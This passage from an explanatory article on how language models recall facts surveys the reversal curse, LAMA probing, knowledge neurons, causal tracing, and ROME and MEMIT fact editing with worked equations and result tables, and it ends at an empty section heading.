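# Factual recall, the reversal curse and whether language models know facts

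## Facts, prompts and the parts of a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and calculates which words are likely to come next. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. The finished model can answer many factual questions without looking anything up, an ability called factual recall. Researchers have measured this ability, traced part of it to particular places inside the models, and tried to change single facts there. They have also found that a model that learned a fact in one order often cannot produce it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), and Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry were still comparing remedies for it in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026).

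The best-known example concerns the actor Tom Cruise. When Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, who Cruise's mother was, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, it did not name him. It showed the same asymmetry with many other celebrities and their parents. Zero To Mastery's *Exercise* on the subject, a page from an online course, says newer models probably get both questions right and hints that the study's date is part of the reason, since models trained later could have read about the case.

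When asked, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, and most people would say that a person who could do this knew who she was. But a person who knows that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother can ordinarily also say that Cruise is Pfeiffer's son, since the same fact makes both statements true, and GPT-4 often failed to do this. On a more sceptical view, the model had only a one-way link from one string of words to another.

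Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues for the sceptical description with a different example. Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, then puts the same question to a system built on a language model, and both reply "Burundi". Bob can check his answer against a map, ask somebody else, or argue the point. On Shanahan's account, the bare model has dealt with a different question, which is what words are likely to follow these ones in human writing. "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but this is a fact about words rather than geography. He points out that "little" similarly tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", yet nobody could sensibly claim to know *that twinkle twinkle little*. He accepts saying that a model "stores" or "encodes" knowledge, provided this is meant in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

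The nursery rhyme shows that predicting words differs from knowing facts. It doesn't settle how a particular model makes its predictions, and on that question Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take the other side. A model encounters many descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, and it predicts better if they all activate one internal pattern, which researchers call a feature. Beckmann and Queloz cite an experiment in which Templeton and colleagues found such a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. The feature responded to varied descriptions and pictures of the bridge, and when the experimenters raised its activation to ten times the normal maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. For Beckmann and Queloz, a model that has learned a fact has learned a connection between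 features, such as from the bridge to San Francisco, and the sentence it produces expresses that connection. They concede that the same model also contains memorised scraps of text and crude word statistics. It is therefore more useful to ask what produced a given answer than whether language models in general know facts.

A *string association* links particular words to other words, and may not hold when the wording changes. An *entity association* links the model's internal representation of a thing to that thing's attributes, and holds even when the wording changes. Philosophical accounts of knowledge differ on whether an entity association counts as knowledge. Shanahan would say that it does not, because a bare model, whatever mechanisms it contains, has no access to a world it could check its words against.

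### From tokens to the next word

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, punctuation included. Models of the GPT kind work from left to right. They assign a probability to a whole text by multiplying together the probability of each token given all the tokens before it:

p(w₁, w₂, …, w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁, …, w_N−1)

To write an answer, the system picks a likely next token, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. A chat assistant runs this procedure inside a larger program that keeps track of whose turn it is.

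The network that computes the probabilities is, in most current models, a transformer. It turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step from one layer to the next, at any one token position, as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is what the layer's attention heads add, and m(l) is what its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds. The starting vector, h(0), encodes only the token and its position. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

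Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head computes a vector called a query for the current position, and a key and a value for every position it can draw on. It takes the dot product of the query with each key to measure how well they match, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream at the current position. In the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", for example, a head at "downtown" could give most of its weight to "Needle" and carry over the information the model has assembled there about the building.

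The MLP processes each position separately. A first matrix of weights expands the vector into a larger space, a non-linear function suppresses the weaker activations, and a second matrix returns the result to the original size. Beckmann and Queloz explain how an MLP might hold a fact by imagining that one unit in the middle stands for the Golden Gate Bridge and one unit in the output stands for being in San Francisco. A single large weight between the two would then be enough to make the second active whenever the first was. Real layers usually spread each feature over many units and hold more features than they have units, but the same matrix arithmetic can still turn one direction in the vector space into another.

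An attention head can draw only on its own position and earlier ones. This is because the model is trained to predict the next token at every position, and a head with access to later tokens could copy the answer. The restriction matters a good deal for recall. In the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the vectors at "Tom Cruise" are the same whatever comes after them. The vectors at "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" can take in information about Cruise, but only while that sentence is in the model's input.

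### What the weights hold and what the prompt holds

Developers train a model in stages. In *pretraining*, they run it over a very large collection of text and, after each batch, adjust the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. *Fine-tuning* continues this training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Companies use it to turn a next-token predictor into an assistant, and researchers use it to teach a model invented facts that cannot have been in its pretraining data. The weights don't change after training ends, so every later conversation uses the same ones.

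A model can have a piece of information in two ways. *In-weights* information is learned in training and stored in the weights. *In-context* information is in the current prompt, and the model uses it without any change to the weights. The distinction is standard in the field, and *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) gives one reason it matters. Transformers in that study tended to generalize from in-weights information by applying a rule, and from in-context information by similarity to the examples in the prompt. Large models pretrained on language relied more on rules for in-context information too, so the difference depends partly on the training data.

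A model builds its memory of a prompt afresh each time, as *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) describes, whereas fine-tuning stores new facts in weights whose total size the developers fixed before the new data arrived. P adjustable weights of b bits each can hold at most b × P bits. If fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, the new facts must share that capacity with everything the model learned in pretraining.

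The reversal curse affects facts a model learned in training, but not facts given in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about fictitious people, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, and the model almost never supplied the name when the question gave only the description. They then put the statement in the prompt, after three worked examples, and asked a question in the opposite order. Four sizes of the model, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, reversed the facts without error in every condition but one, in which the smallest model scored 96.67%. The models can therefore reverse a statement, whatever goes wrong with trained facts. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a similar result for Tom Cruise and his mother: GPT-4 connected the two in both directions once both were in the same chat window. Anyone testing in-weights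 recall therefore has to ask the two questions in separate conversations and keep the answer to one out of the prompt for the other.

### Facts as triples and knowledge as completion

To test thousands of facts in a uniform format, researchers write each one as a *fact triple*, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). The format comes from knowledge bases, which are databases, such as Wikidata, that store facts as triples. A *forward query* follows the order in which the model learned the fact, and a *reverse query* follows the opposite order. If the training text gave the Space Needle first and Seattle second, "What city is the Space Needle in?" is a forward query.

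Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, used triples to test language models. Their test, LAMA, fills in the subject of a template such as "[S] was born in [O]", leaves the object blank, and has the model rank about 21,000 candidate tokens for the blank. They defined a model as *knowing* a fact if it can predict the missing object in such a sentence. This working definition let them compare models with conventional databases on equal terms.

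Their strongest model was BERT-large, the larger version of a 2018 Google model that learns to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. They left out the early GPT models, partly because OpenAI had not yet released the large GPT-2. On T-REx, a set of about 34,000 Wikidata facts covering 41 relations, BERT-large ranked the right token first 32.3% of the time. That is only 10.3 points above the 22.0% baseline from always giving the most common object for each relation, whatever the subject.

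BERT-large's average score combines very different results for different kinds of relation. On one-to-one relations such as *capital of*, which made up fewer than a thousand of the facts, it scored 74.5%. The constant guess got under 2%, so a general preference for common answers can't explain the model's score. On relations in which many subjects go with many objects, the model scored 24.3%, barely two points above the constant guess. Petroni and colleagues warned that the model might score well for the wrong reasons, since it could have learned which objects tend to occur near which subjects.

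Some of their sample questions can also be answered without knowing the fact, from clues in the wording. BERT-large completed "The original language of Mon oncle Benjamin is" with "French", which someone who had never heard of the film could guess from the language of its title. *K-Adapter* (2020) explains that a later version of the test, LAMA-UHN, removes questions that are easy to answer from the names alone. *CoLAKE* (2020) reports that without these questions, the score of BERT-base, a smaller model, drops from 32.5% to 23.3% on T-REx and from 11.4% to 5.7% on Google-RE, a set about people's births and deaths. A good part of the original score evidently came from clues in the wording, though the part that remains is not negligible.

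*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) adds a negation to some of LAMA's questions and puts an irrelevant word in front of others, as in "Talk? Birds can" followed by a blank. Someone who knows that birds fly has no reason to change their answer because of the extra word. The paper adds this word only to questions that BERT-large had already answered correctly, so any change of answer is evidence against the idea that the first answer expressed settled knowledge.

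Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, distinguished the ways a model may reach a correct completion. Given "Astrid Lindgren was born in", a model may produce "Sweden" because it has memorised where the author was born, because it tends to place people with Swedish-sounding names in Sweden, or more or less at random. They looked at 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model, completes correctly, and which Meng and colleagues had used to study where models store facts. Of these completions, 510 probably rested on shortcuts like the one based on names, and 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the facts. The second figure is based on a rough proxy, the number of views of a subject's Wikipedia page, and the two groups may overlap. Even with these caveats, the completions appear to be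 a mix of recall and other processes, whereas earlier work had treated them all as recall.

Rewording the question does not distinguish these cases either. Saynova and colleagues counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt. They then tested prompts about invented subjects and collected 8,352 prompt-answer pairs from GPT-2 XL that met this criterion, although there was no fact to recall. An entity association should survive rewording, but guesses based on names do too, so a test for the association must also rule out such guesses.

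Researchers still normally score models by how many answers they get right. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), for instance, reports the accuracy of open models on everyday trivia, and Google's Gemma-3-27B scores between 62% and 78% depending on the period the questions come from. Such figures are good for comparing models or deciding how far to rely on one, but they don't show whether a correct answer came from recall, a clue in the wording or a lucky guess.

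GPT-4's answer about Tom Cruise's mother looks like recall. Nothing in his name suggests Pfeiffer, and a model that guessed the most common name for a mother would be unlikely to produce hers. That answer alone would have counted as knowing the fact under LAMA, because Petroni and colleagues blanked out only the objects of their triples. They noted that a test could also ask for subjects by adding reversed relations, such as *contained by* alongside *contains*. If they had done this for parents and children, a model like GPT-4 would have passed when asked for Cruise's mother but failed when asked for her son.

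## The claim that facts are stored in middle-layer MLPs

Test scores don't show how a model reaches its answers, so researchers also have to study its activations and weights. Much of this work concerns the MLP layers. It has led to the claim that when a GPT-style model reads the name of a subject, MLP layers partway up the stack supply what the model has learned about that subject. The best-known version of this claim comes from Meng and colleagues, who built on two earlier studies that used other models and measured rather different things.

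### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, read the two weight matrices of an MLP layer as a key-value memory, a store in which an input pattern (the key) brings out an associated output (the value). The i-th row of the first matrix is a key, kᵢ, and the i-th row of the second is its value, vᵢ. Leaving out constant terms, the layer's output for an input x is

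FF(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … + f(x · kₙ) vₙ

The dot product x · kᵢ measures how well the input matches the key. The non-linear function f converts the match into a weight on the value. In their model, f turns negative numbers into zero. Each key-value pair belongs to one neuron in the middle of the layer. These keys and values are separate from those of the attention heads, though the arithmetic is similar. The main difference is that attention weights sum to one.

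The equation holds for any MLP of this type, trained or untrained, so it can't show what a layer has stored. To find out, Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer, left-to-right model with 247 million parameters, trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. They picked 160 of its 65,536 keys at random and found the 25 training passages that activated each key most. Graduate students who looked for patterns in these passages found at least one for every key, and between 65% and 80% of the passages fitted one. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow, such as passages ending with the word "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards more of them concerned meaning, and one key responded to text about television shows.

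To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues converted each one into a score for every token in the vocabulary, much as the model does with its final vector. They then took the passage that most activated the matching key and checked whether the value's top-scoring token came next. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. In the upper layers the rate of matches rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected from choosing tokens at random. A single value rarely determined a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-scoring token differed from that of every individual value in it.

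None of these measurements concerned facts about particular subjects. One value promoted the token "each", and its key responded to "But when bees and wasps resemble", a pairing that reflects English usage more than any fact about wasps. Meng and colleagues later wrote that the study had found memories "of entities and information associated with that entity", which goes beyond what its experiments tested. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes MLP layers as keys and values, but more cautiously presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of what they do.

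### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for facts directly. Their model was BERT-base, the smaller relative of BERT-large, with 12 layers and 3,072 MLP neurons in each. Given "The capital of Ireland is" and a blank, they wanted to know how much each neuron contributed to the probability of "Dublin". They used a method called integrated gradients, which raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value w and adds up the effect on the answer along the way:

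attribution = w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

Here P(αw) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has a fraction α of its normal activation, and P′ is the rate at which that probability changes with activation. For a single neuron, the integral equals P(w) − P(0), the amount by which switching off only that neuron would lower the probability of the correct answer. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

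A neuron can score highly because it helps with the wording of a prompt, so Dai and colleagues put each fact into several differently worded prompts and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of them. Across 27,738 facts, this left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the topmost layers. The number is small partly because they adjusted the cut-off until the average fell between two and five. The overlap between the sets is more informative, since two facts with the same relation shared only 1.23 neurons on average and two facts with different relations shared almost none.

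The interventions give better evidence that these neurons matter. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31.17%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. The selected neurons' activity also depended on the relation expressed in the text. Those for Ireland and Dublin were most active on web text that called Dublin the capital, and least active on text that mentioned both places without doing so. Dai and colleagues also edited the neurons' values by subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding eight times the vector for a new one. This made the new answer the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

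These neurons clearly contribute to the answers. But switching them off left about 70% of the original probability in place, so much of what supports an answer must lie elsewhere. It is also doubtful that the method is specific to facts. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search in BERT for the grammatical agreement between words like "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. They found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". If the search finds a handful of influential neurons for a rule of grammar as readily as for a fact, finding them for a fact is weak evidence that the MLP contains a special store of facts. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store complex patterns of token use, and they decline to call these patterns knowledge.

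### Causal tracing

Dai and colleagues examined only the blank, where BERT predicts the answer, while Meng and colleagues examined every token position in all 48 layers of GPT-2 XL. Their method, *causal tracing*, damages the model's input, restores one internal state at a time and measures how much the probability of the correct answer recovers. It compares three runs of the model on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct answer is "Seattle".

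In the *clean run*, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenters save the vector at every position and layer.

The *corrupted run* adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the token vectors. The rest of the prompt is intact, but the model has lost much of the information that identifies the building, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.

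The *restored run* adds the noise again but replaces the damaged vector at one chosen position and layer with the one saved from the clean run. The model then computes everything that depends on that vector as usual. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, the restored vector carried information that the answer depends on.

Writing P for the probability of the correct object in each run, the *total effect* of the damage and the *indirect effect* of the restored state are

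TE = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

IE = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Meng and colleagues averaged these quantities over 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly, using ten noise samples for each. The correct object's average probability was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the loss.

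The last layers also had strong effects at the last token of the prompt, as expected, since the model's prediction is computed from that position. The new finding was the earlier site, at "Needle". The vector there cannot depend on the later words "is in downtown", so whatever the model recalls at that point must be information about the Space Needle in general.

To separate the effects of MLPs and attention, Meng and colleagues restored only what one kind of module adds to the residual stream. Restoring a single layer's contribution had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, for the group centred on layer 17, while restoring attention contributions recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. Because the 6.6 points come from restoring ten layers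 together, they are not evidence that any single layer holds a fact.

Meng and colleagues also tested whether the effect of restoring a vector at the subject depends on later MLPs. They repeated the restoration while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their damaged values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then no longer helped, whereas restoring one in a higher layer helped about as much as before. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such difference. The middle-layer MLPs therefore seem to turn a representation of the subject into something the model needs for the answer, and this process seems to be mostly complete above those layers.

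Meng and colleagues show exceptions to these averages in their appendix. In the prompt about who made Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows" instead of the last word of the name. In the prompt about where Madame de Montesson died, it was "Madame". A model can guess a French place of death from a French title alone, so the average trace probably mixes recall with the kind of shortcut that Saynova and colleagues later reported in GPT-2 XL.

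Niu and colleagues see a contradiction between Dai and colleagues, who placed facts in the top layers, and Meng and colleagues, who placed them in the middle ones. The two results may be compatible, because Dai and colleagues looked only where BERT produces the answer and so could not have found an earlier step at the subject. The methods also differ. When Meng and colleagues applied integrated gradients to GPT-2 XL, the results were scattered, and neither the last subject token nor the middle MLPs stood out.

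### Writing a fact with ROME

From the traces, Meng and colleagues hypothesised that each middle-layer MLP takes in a vector that encodes a subject and outputs properties the model has memorised about it. In their account, these outputs add up over the middle layers, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the last token. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. To test this, they tried to write new facts into a single layer, using a method they called *Rank-One Model Editing* (ROME).

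ROME changes only the MLP's second matrix, W. Geva and colleagues treated each neuron as a separate memory. Meng and colleagues instead took the activations of all the neurons in the middle of the layer, at the subject's last token, as one key vector, and the layer's output as its value. On this view W is a *linear associative memory*, a matrix that turns each stored key into approximately the right value by ordinary multiplication. If the columns of K are the keys already stored and the columns of V are their values, the best W minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

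W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

Meng and colleagues assume that training has left W at this optimum. They now want a new matrix, W′, that gives a new key k exactly the value v and otherwise disturbs the old pairs as little as possible. That means minimising ‖W′K − V‖² under the condition W′k = v. The standard method for such problems, Lagrange multipliers, adds one term to the equation, in which Λ is a vector still to be found:

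W′ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ kᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V. With C = K Kᵀ, the result is

W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

and the condition W′k = v fixes the remaining vector:

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀ k)

The numerator is the value the layer should give minus the one it gives now. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, which makes a matrix of rank one and gives the method its name. Nobody can list the keys a model has memorised, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 key vectors they recorded while the model read Wikipedia.

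A two-dimensional example shows what C⁻¹ does. Let the key for the Space Needle be (1, 0), and the key for Pike Place Market, also in Seattle, be (0.6, 0.8). In the values, let the first number stand for Seattle and the second for Paris, so both landmarks have the value (1, 0). The matrix with rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0) stores both facts. To move the Space Needle to Paris, we have to change the output for its key from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a change of (−1, 1).

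For these two keys, C has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and C⁻¹k for the Space Needle is (1, −0.75). The dot product of this vector with the Space Needle's own key is 1, so the Space Needle gets the full change. The dot product with Pike Place Market's key is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the market's value stays the same. The new matrix has rows (0, 1.25) and (1, −0.75). Multiplying it by the two keys gives Paris for the Space Needle and Seattle for the market. If we had used k in place of C⁻¹k, the dot product with the market's key would have been 0.6, so the market would have received 0.6 of the change. Its value would then have been (0.4, 0.6), which is closer to Paris than to Seattle.

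A real layer handles far more keys than its vectors have dimensions, so an edit cannot be orthogonal to all of them. The formula then spreads the disturbance to minimize the total squared error.

To compute k, Meng and colleagues put short random texts before the subject's name, recorded the MLP's activations at the name's last token, and averaged them. To find v for the intended statement, they adjusted the layer's output at the subject until the model gave the new object a high probability. A second term in the search objective kept the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to what they were before, so that the edit would change the building's location but not what kind of thing it was. They then applied the formula at layer 18, near the centre of the effect they had traced. Each edit took about two seconds.

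### What the CounterFact tests found

An edit can be too narrow, so that the model only repeats a new sentence, or too broad, so that it places every landmark in Paris. An existing test, zsRE, could not detect overly broad edits well because it checked for damage using randomly chosen, unrelated facts. Every editing method that Meng and colleagues tried on it scored about as well as the unedited model on those facts.

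They therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for an editing method to insert, most of which the model assigns a lower probability than the truth. In one record, the edit moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The *efficacy score* is the share of edits after which the model assigns the false object a higher probability than the true one, in the wording used for the edit. The *paraphrase score* applies the same test to other wordings, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in". The *neighbourhood score* uses similar subjects that share the original object, such as a Turkish bank headquartered in Ankara, and measures how often the model still assigns the true object a higher probability than the false one.

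The table gives the results on 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL, as percentages. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three, so one poor result lowers it sharply. Both fine-tuning methods change the MLP weights of one layer, and the constrained version limits how much each weight can change. KE and MEND each train a second network to predict the weight changes, and "CF" marks versions trained on CounterFact records.

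| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
| KE-CF | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 | 18.1 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND-CF | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
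| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Nearly every method could insert the statement, but most either failed on other wordings or spread the new object to neighbouring subjects. ROME largely avoided both problems. On 2,000 records for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it scored 99.9% on the original wording, 99.1% on paraphrases and 78.9% on neighbouring subjects. These scores only count which of two objects is more probable, and the margins are slightly less favourable to ROME. In GPT-2 XL, the false object led the true one by an average of 97.9 percentage points in the original wording, but by 62.7 points in paraphrases.

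The edits also affected what the model wrote when it wasn't asked directly for the fact. After an edit that put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, GPT-2 XL wrote that the tower stood across from St Peter's Basilica. Meng and colleagues also tried editing attention weights in a late layer. The model with that edit repeated that the tower was in Rome, but when asked what the Eiffel Tower was, it called it a symbol of France. In the terms used earlier, the attention edit looks like a string association and the MLP edit more like an entity association.

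Meng and colleagues also ran ROME at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last token of the subject and generalised best around layer 18, within the range where tracing had found the MLPs to be important. They took this as confirmation that middle-layer MLPs store factual associations, and said they now understood how the associations are stored as well as where.

In the experiment, changing one MLP matrix was enough to change what GPT-2 XL produces about a subject across many wordings, so such a matrix *can* hold a factual association. This doesn't show that the original association was in that matrix. The search for v can return any vector that leads the rest of the model to the new object, including one strong enough to override what other layers still contribute about the old one. And if any middle layer could store any fact, as Meng and colleagues conjectured, a successful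 edit at layer 18 can't show which layers held the fact before. Niu and colleagues report that Hase and colleagues later found discrepancies between tracing results and edit success. ROME's edits also work in only one direction, so the reverse statement needs a separate edit.

### Many facts and other models

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and repeated edits interfere with one another. In GPT-J it performed well up to about ten edits and was deteriorating by 32. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts and called the result MEMIT. It drops the requirement that each new key produce its value exactly, and minimises the squared error over old and new pairs together. The change to a layer's matrix is then

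Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ contains the new keys, R contains the differences between the desired values and the layer's current outputs, and C₀ stands for the keys already stored, as C does in ROME. MEMIT also divides the work between layers. In GPT-J it first finds, for each fact, a vector at layer 8 that would make the model produce the new object. It then goes through layers 3 to 8 in order and changes each so that it supplies a roughly equal part of the difference.

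After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT had an efficacy score of 98.9%, a paraphrase score of 88.6% and a neighbourhood score of 73.7%. Its overall score was 85.8, compared with 50.3 for ROME applied one fact after another. Fine-tuning scored 67.6, but the model then produced highly repetitive text. MEMIT scored 82.0 on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters.

MEMIT also uses a looser idea of location than the conjecture behind ROME, because it treats several layers as jointly responsible for a fact. This fits the earlier finding that restoring a single MLP layer's output made almost no difference. "Middle" is a loose description too, since layers 3 to 8 are in the first third of GPT-J's 28 layers, and the peaks in GPT-2 XL were about a third of the way up.

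The importance of MLPs relative to attention also varies by model. Meng and colleagues had already noticed that attention in the first layers played a larger part in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked modules in several families of models and measured the effect on factual predictions. In most GPT models and in Meta's LLaMA 3.1-8B, blocking the early MLP layers did the most damage. In the smaller LLaMA 3.2-3B and most of Alibaba's Qwen models, the early attention layers mattered most. Of three models that DeepSeek had adapted from LLaMA and Qwen, one depended on early MLPs, another depended on both kinds of layer, and the third showed no consistent pattern.

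## How a stored fact is retrieved

Causal tracing identified two places that matter for an answer: the last token of the subject's name, at early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt, at late layers. It did not show what information passes between them or how the model selects the attribute requested in the prompt. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied both questions in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They tested each model on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it already completed correctly.

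Geva and colleagues give the example "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". On their account, this takes three steps. In the first, which they call *enrichment*, the early MLP layers add many attributes of the company to the residual stream at "Music", the last token of the subject. In the second, information about the relation, ownership, moves to the last token of the prompt, "by". In the third, attention heads in the upper layers extract "Apple" from the vector at "Music" and add it to the residual stream at "by", where the model makes its prediction.

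### Enriching the subject

Geva and colleagues converted each subject's vector into vocabulary scores to see what it contains, as the earlier study had done with MLP values. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for Iron Man included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens for each subject appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about it, leaving out common words. At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at other positions. The token vectors that enter the first layer, averaged over a subject's tokens, gave a share of only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J.

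The attributes must therefore come from inside the network. Geva and colleagues set the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero for ten consecutive layers. When they did this in the early layers of GPT-2 XL, the share of related words at layer 40 fell by about 88%. Removing the attention outputs instead lowered it by less than 30%.

Converting a middle-layer vector into vocabulary scores is approximate and works poorly in early layers, so the method might cause some of the rise. Geva and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole trend, because the share keeps rising in the last few layers, where the approximation is better. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports supporting evidence from newer models. A linear readout recovered attributes from the subject vectors of Llama models with some success at layer 0 and more at later layers.

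Retrieving many attributes at once makes sense because the vector at "Music" cannot depend on the later words "is owned by". *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes LLaDA-8B, which doesn't have this restriction because it fills in blanks using the words on both sides. Its first attention layer mixes the wording of the relation into the subject's vectors. Letting the subject tokens attend only to the relation recovered 84% of that layer's effect. A left-to-right model can mix the relation into the subject's vectors only if the relation comes first, as in "The owner of Beats Music is".

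### Blocking attention

Only attention moves information between positions, so Geva and colleagues tested the second and third steps by blocking it. Setting a head's matching score for two positions to minus infinity makes the attention weight between them zero, so the head cannot move information from one to the other. Geva and colleagues blocked the last position's attention to chosen words this way, across nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking a single layer would have been a weak test, because the same information could cross in the layer before.

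Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked at earlier layers whether the subject or the relation came first in the prompt. In the example, "by" therefore receives information about ownership before information from the enriched vector at "Music". Causal tracing could not have found this order because it measures where a vector can restore the answer, whereas blocking measures when information travels.

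Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained a simple classifier to tell which of five relations a text expressed. Its only input was what individual attention heads in LLaMA 3 and Qwen3 models add just before the model writes the second name. It was right about 90% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When they kept only what the heads had carried over from the first name, accuracy fell to about 65%, so much of the information about the relation comes from other words. A classifier can find information that the model never uses, so the blocking experiments are better evidence that recall depends on that information.

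### Extracting the answer

For the third step, Geva and colleagues converted what each attention layer adds at the last position into vocabulary scores. They counted an extraction when the top-scoring token matched the model's final answer. Attention extracted the answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, and MLPs did so for 31.3%. When the last position could not attend to the subject, the figure for attention fell to 30.2%.

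The heads raised the attribute's rank from about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector to first in the attention output. Extraction also depends on enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave the later attention layers an early, unenriched version of the subject's vectors, the extraction rate dropped by up to half.

The models store some links between subjects and attributes in the weights of attention heads, as well as in the MLPs. Multiplying a head's value matrix by its output matrix gives an approximate table of which tokens the head promotes when it attends to a given token. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% of those in GPT-J, at least one head's table listed the answer among the top ten entries for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, these entries came from 150 heads, mostly between layers 24 and 45.

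These averages probably include some guesses. Geva and colleagues collected their prompts using Meng and colleagues' procedure, which Saynova and colleagues found also lets in completions based on shortcuts. About a third of the prompts showed no extraction by attention, possibly because the test was too strict, since it required a single layer's output to rank the right answer first.

### Adding up partial answers

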